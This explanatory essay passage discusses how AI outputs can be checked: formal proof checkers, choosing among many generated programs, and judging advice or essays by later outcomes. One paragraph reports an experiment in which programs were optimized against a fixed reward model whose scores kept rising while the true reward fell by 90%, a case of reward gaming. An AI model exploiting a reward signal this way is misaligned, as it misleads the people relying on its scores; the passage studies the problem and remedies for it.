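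A test of this kind also removes the danger in heavy selection. Reddy and Karmakar used computers to search for short programs that turned given numbers into the right results. A program picked at random got about 8% of the results right. Running 2,048 candidates and keeping the best raised this to 83%. A judge that had learned to predict success from how a program looked did best when choosing from about 512 candidates. When it chose from 2,048, its top pick was right only 10% of the time.

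Even in mathematics, correctness is only part of quality. Five days after the first proof, a version of 76,000 lines appeared. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean accepts both, so preferring one still takes human judgment. Most mathematicians would presumably rather have the shorter one, and would prefer a proof that explains why the hypothesis is true to either.

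A checker needs an exact statement of what counts as success, and nobody can write one for a good essay. Spangher and colleagues' long lists of criteria still missed part of what people liked in a story. A program could confirm an essay's quotations and arithmetic, leaving annotators more time for the argument, but they would still have to judge whether it was fair or worth making. Advice is also hard to check because it makes claims about the world. Reddy and Karmakar give the example of "this drug target is promising", which no one knows how to state in a form a proof checker could verify. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't show that a premise such as "the patient has eczema" is true.

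When we can't prove that an answer is good, we can sometimes judge it by its results. In another of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, a fixed reward model gave higher and higher scores to programs as they got worse, until the true reward had fallen by 90%. When they kept retraining the model on the actual results of a tenth of the programs, the true reward ended up six times as high. A developer could do something similar with advice by finding out later what happened to the people who followed it.

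Running a program gives results in seconds, but medical advice is harder to judge by its results because most rashes clear up whatever the advice. If 80% of patients recover after ordinary advice and 85% after better advice, detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 patients in each group, and the model could not learn from it for weeks. An essay may have no later outcome except what its readers come to think of it.
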